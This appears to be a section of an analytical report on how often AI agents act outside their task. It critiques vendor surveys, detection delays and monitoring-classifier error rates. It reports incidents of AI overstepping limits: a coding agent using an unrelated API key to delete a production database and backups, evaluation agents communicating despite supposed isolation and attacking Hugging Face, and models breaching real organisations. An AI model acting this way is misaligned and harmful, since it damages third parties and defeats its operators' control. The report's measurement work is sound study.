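The number of actions counted as outside an agent's task depends on how such actions are defined, for example on whether the definition covers John's query to the marketing agent. The count also misses any action that left no trace or was logged as an employee's.

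The rate at which agents overstep can vary widely depending on whether it is measured per tool call, per deletion or per task. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls while tidying a repository, and one of them deletes twelve branches, three of which belong to a colleague who still needs them. It would be correct to say that the agent overstepped in 2% of its tool calls, 25% of its deletions or 100% of its tasks.

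Most published figures use a fourth denominator, the number of companies or people who answered a survey.

### What companies report

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells a gateway for agents. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 65% had experienced an agent acting outside its intended scope. In TechInformed's breakdown, that 65% is made up of 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who reported a near miss. Just over a third of respondents knew of no case, and 1% were unsure.

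Delinea, which sells access-control software, ran a larger survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries. Delinea (2026) reports that 87% of the leaders said an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* adds that three-quarters of this group, or about 65% of all the leaders, had confirmed it, while the rest only suspected it. The match with EMA's figure is a coincidence, since Delinea asked only about sensitive data and included tools that are not agents.

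The password-manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff in the United States. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that agents at about four in ten organisations reach data they aren't approved to access. Waxell's *AI Agents Touch 2x Approved Data* reports that the survey ran from 26 May to 3 June 2026 and covered companies with at least 250 employees.

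A fourth survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, appeared with comments from Illumio, which sells software that limits connections between systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, three in four organisations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter had an AI system connect to another system without security approval, and similar shares had one access data it shouldn't have or start an unapproved action.

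| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Delinea | 2,254 IT and security leaders | An AI tool or agent accessed sensitive data beyond its scope, confirmed or suspected, in the past year | 87% |
| 1Password, in Help Net Security | 1,000 security and engineering staff | Agents reach data outside their approval | About 40% |
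| Illumio, in Help Net Security | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |

Averaging these results would be wrong because they measure different things. 1Password asked about what agents can access, which is part of their authority. An agent can have access to payroll files for a year without opening one. Illumio's "warning sign" may involve no action at all. EMA's wording, as TechInformed reports it, covers actions outside either the "intended scope or authorized access", so it combines out-of-scope actions with unauthorised ones.

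The surveys also questioned different groups. EMA included organisations that were still evaluating agents, while Delinea required only that an organisation used AI. 1Password reports some answers as shares of developers, such as the 47% who had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions buried in a document, web page or other material. If three of those developers remembered the same event at the same company, it would count three times.

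Surveys that ask broader questions count other kinds of events. Dashlane, another password-manager company, found that 72% of IT and security executives had experienced an incident involving an agent's "credentials or access", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Fifth of UK Employees Share Passwords with AI*. That wording could include the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025, which did not require the AI tool to act outside its task. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) describes how attackers stole access tokens that customers had granted to the AI chat tool and used them to take data from hundreds of companies. A month after its first report, Delinea (2026) published another survey in which 84% of organisations using AI in critical business applications had an "AI-related issue", a category that includes incorrect financial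 transactions.

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 53% of respondents said that agents occasionally or sometimes exceed their permissions. In the association's announcement of the results, the chief executive of Zenity, an agent-security company, said that scope violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". His figure probably also counts respondents who chose a milder answer, such as "rarely", in which case "routine" overstates how often violations happen.

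News reports have also misstated some of the figures. TechInformed's breakdown shows that EMA's 29% for out-of-scope actions with a measurable effect is a share of all respondents. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* applies it only to companies that had an out-of-scope action, which would reduce the share to 19% of the sample. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* gives 99.7% as the share of Delinea's respondents who reported or suspected out-of-scope access, but that is the share with a formal AI policy, and the correct figure is 87%.

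### How far to trust the answers

All four sponsors sell or are building something to address the problem their survey describes. *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026) presents EMA's results on Cequence's blog and then recommends Cequence's gateway. Sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers to put in a headline, though their commercial interest doesn't make the figures false.

Cequence reports that 94% of leaders are confident that their agents don't have too much access, but only 33% grant agents just the access they need. The 94% includes leaders who were only somewhat confident. IT Brew reports that 48.5% were very confident, which is much closer to the 33%.

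Respondents, by contrast, may have reasons to understate the problem. A security leader who reports an out-of-scope action is admitting that a control failed, and one who claims good visibility of agents is praising their own department. Answers about visibility vary widely. The data-security company Rubrik surveyed more than 1,600 leaders and warned that they had probably overestimated their visibility, according to IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen*. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility, but 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year.

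| What respondents claimed | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that they know about every agent | 92% | Dashlane, in Infosecurity Magazine |
| Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% | Illumio, in Help Net Security |
| High confidence in their visibility into agents | 68% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Able to see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% | Illumio, in Help Net Security |
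| Full visibility into the agents in their environment | 23% | Rubrik, in IDM |

The same people gave both Illumio figures, so the 35-point drop is due to the narrower wording alone. Even 49% is hard to believe if "every action" includes what scripts do after a tool call starts them. In Toyoda and colleagues' tests, harness rules and a gateway together evaluated 7 of 15 actions.

Leaders and engineers may also describe the same company differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that only 3% of EMA's respondents said their agents share or inherit credentials from user or service accounts. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that 53% of engineers log agent actions under their own identities or access tokens, according to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026). The samples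 differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many leaders described company policy rather than what engineers say they do.

A company that monitors its agents badly will also look safer in a survey. Suppose two companies each have 100 out-of-scope actions a year. One notices half of them and will almost certainly report at least one. The other has a 1 in 200 chance of noticing each action, so it has a 39% chance of having anything to report (1 − 0.995^100). According to Dasher, 46.1% of EMA's respondents could not easily produce a complete record of an agent's actions over the previous 30 days. If one of them said they knew of no out-of-scope actions, that is weak evidence that none occurred.

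EMA's report makes a causal claim that its data don't support. In a passage quoted by IT Brew, it calls the growing gap between what agents may do and what they need to do "the direct mechanism" that turns excess access into "the 65% incident rate". The explanation is plausible, and narrower permissions would have prevented several of the cases described earlier. But the 65% is a share of organisations, not a rate of incidents. To support the explanation, EMA would at least have to show that organisations with broader permissions reported more out-of-scope actions than others.

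### Who notices, and when

Two surveys asked how quickly companies find an out-of-scope action. In EMA's survey, 32.2% said they could detect and contain one automatically within minutes, while 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work. Delinea's survey asked about the most recent case, which left less room for idealised answers. According to Clubic, 19% detected it as it happened and 55% took a day or longer.

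*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a third figure, which looks more favourable. In a survey of 600 chief information security officers for the security company Trellix, detection and response together took 15 hours on average. If 55% of cases take at least 24 hours to detect, the average detection time must be at least 13.2 hours, even if the rest are detected instantly. The two surveys could therefore both be right only if nearly all of the slow cases took little more than a day to detect and the response was quick, or if respondents had different kinds of incident in mind.

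These figures probably understate the real delays, because a survey can include only cases that someone has already found. Staff may also keep quiet about what they notice. Help Net Security's account of the Delinea survey mentions employees who saw an AI tool access more information than they expected and never reported it.

Sometimes damage is the first sign that an agent has acted outside its task. Seven of EMA's 202 respondents said they most often learn of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. Help Net Security's article on the 1Password survey quotes two people at mid-sized companies. At one company, an agent with overly broad access took data from the wrong system, which made reports inaccurate, and staff needed "a while" to trace the error. At the other, an agent used an expired credential, and nobody knew until a major system outage. The administrator quoted from that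 company said it had almost no audit trail for accounts that don't belong to people.

Only in the first case did the agent clearly act outside its task. In the second, the credential may have stopped working while the agent was doing what its owners wanted, in which case the company had only an outage and a logging failure. A survey of "incidents" would probably count both.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

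Reports of individual incidents describe what the agent did, which the percentages leave out. The case closest to everyday company work happened at PocketOS in April 2026. According to Clubic, which repeats Delinea's account, a coding agent working in a test environment ran into an error with its credentials. It found an API key unrelated to its task and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds.

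The service evidently accepted the key, so its rules permitted the deletion. But the agent's work was in the test environment, and the key was unrelated to that work. The case begins like the token search in Anthropic's log, but here the agent found a key and used it.

The deletion was probably easy to detect, since missing production data is hard to overlook. But even the fastest third of EMA's respondents, who can contain an action within minutes, would have been too late. A check on the deletion itself, or a key without permission to delete backups, might have stopped it.

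### When the AI companies' own agents overstepped

Several of the most serious known cases involve companies that build the models. The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 has the clearest chronology. OpenAI was running agents in a cyber evaluation, a test of how well models can attack computer systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the agents as supposedly isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face's real systems.

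The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

The agents wrote their messages while the attack was being prepared and carried out, which left plenty of material to explain it. METR later used such messages to examine the agents' motives and concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them. But a record helps people detect an attack only if someone reads it in time and recognises what it means.

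Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that two Claude models and an internal model breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A model's task in a cyber evaluation is to attack, so whether an action is out of scope depends on its target. Because these tests were misconfigured, some of the fault lies with the people who set them up.

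Pogorelec also mentions that an OpenAI agent opened non-public files from Medicare, a public health-insurance programme, on 18 June 2026. The government received notice on 10 September.

| Case | Action | Later event | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Attack began on 11 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | Attack began on 11 July | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 9 days |
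| Medicare files | Agent opened them on 18 June | Government received notice on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Earliest breach in April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | 91 to 120 days |

Only the 9-day interval measures how long the responsible company took to recognise what its agents had done. The last two intervals end when someone informed the government or the public, so they include any time spent investigating or deciding whether to disclose, and detection may have come much earlier. For an affected organisation that has not noticed anything itself, the time until it is told matters more than the time until detection, because it can't protect its systems or inform its users before then.

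The Medicare dates also illustrate why surveys miss cases that are discovered late. Cequence published EMA's survey results on 31 August, ten days before the government received notice. If the officials responsible for those files had taken the survey and had no other warning, they could truthfully have said they knew of no case.

These incidents show that agents can cause serious harm outside their task, and that the affected organisation may learn of it before the agent's operator does. They are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because a company that investigates and publishes its failures will have more known incidents than one that does neither. Agents in a cyber evaluation also receive tools and goals that an invoice agent would never have, so the cases are weak evidence about invoice processing, even though the models may be the same.

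In the Hugging Face case, about 700 of 1,200 agents, or 58%, joined the attack. They were exchanging messages during a single evaluation, so one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others. Because these were not 1,200 independent trials, the 58% figure does not give the probability that any one agent will attack something.

### From companies to tasks

A company that wants to estimate its own risk needs a rate per task or per action, and the surveys leave that almost entirely open. Suppose every company runs *n* independent tasks a year, and each task has the same probability *p* of an out-of-scope action. The share of companies with at least one such action is then

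1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this to EMA's 65% gives *p* = 1 − 0.35^(1/*n*). Finding *n* requires knowing how many agents a company has and how much they do.

Nudge Security's product monitors companies' use of online software and collects data automatically. According to Help Net Security, this data shows that customers with any agents have a median of seven, and about 44% of those customers have more than ten. This is better evidence than a survey answer because it doesn't depend on what a manager remembers. But it covers only one company's customers and counts agents, not their tasks or actions.

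With seven agents, and 50 working weeks of five days, EMA's result is compatible with all of these rates:

| Tasks per agent | Tasks per company in a year | Rate that would give 65% |
|---|---|---|
| One a week | 350 | 1 in 330 |
| Ten a day | 17,500 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 100 a day | 175,000 | 1 in 170,000 |

The highest rate is 500 times the lowest. The calculation also assumes that companies notice every overstep, that all of them use agents equally, and that EMA's respondents were thinking of a single year. If companies noticed only one overstep in ten, each rate would be ten times as high. A later survey could find 90% of companies affected even if agents overstepped less often per task, because the share of affected companies rises with use.

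Companies that run agents on a large scale have better data. In comparing manual approval with auto mode, Anthropic counted only the sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Its percentages can't be converted into a rate for ordinary use unless Anthropic also publishes how many sessions the systems examined and how many harmful ones they missed.

A classifier's alarms could provide another estimate, after a correction for its errors. If it flags a share *f* of all actions, catches a share *d* of the out-of-scope ones and wrongly flags a share *a* of the rest, the true rate is

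(*f* − *a*) ÷ (*d* − *a*)

Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode give a detection rate *d* of 0.83 and a false-alarm rate *a* of 0.004. If the classifier flagged 0.5% of a company's tool calls, the estimated rate of out-of-scope actions would be 0.12%, or about one call in 830. But Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 calls, and chance alone could put the true rate between about 0.3% and 0.5%. At 0.5%, the estimate falls to zero. When out-of-scope actions are rare, a small uncertainty about false alarms can be as large as the rate the company is trying to measure.

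Laboratory tests avoid this difficulty because the researchers decide in advance what is in scope and count every run, but their results vary widely. Leaving aside what any control stopped, agents overstepped in 7% of the runs in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, 29% of the tasks in Zheng and colleagues' test of ActPlane and 56% of the changes attempted in Ji and colleagues' study. In the last two, the researchers chose tasks that invite an overstep. None of these percentages is a reasonable estimate of how often agents overstep in a company that mostly gives them routine work, such as fixing parsers and processing invoices.
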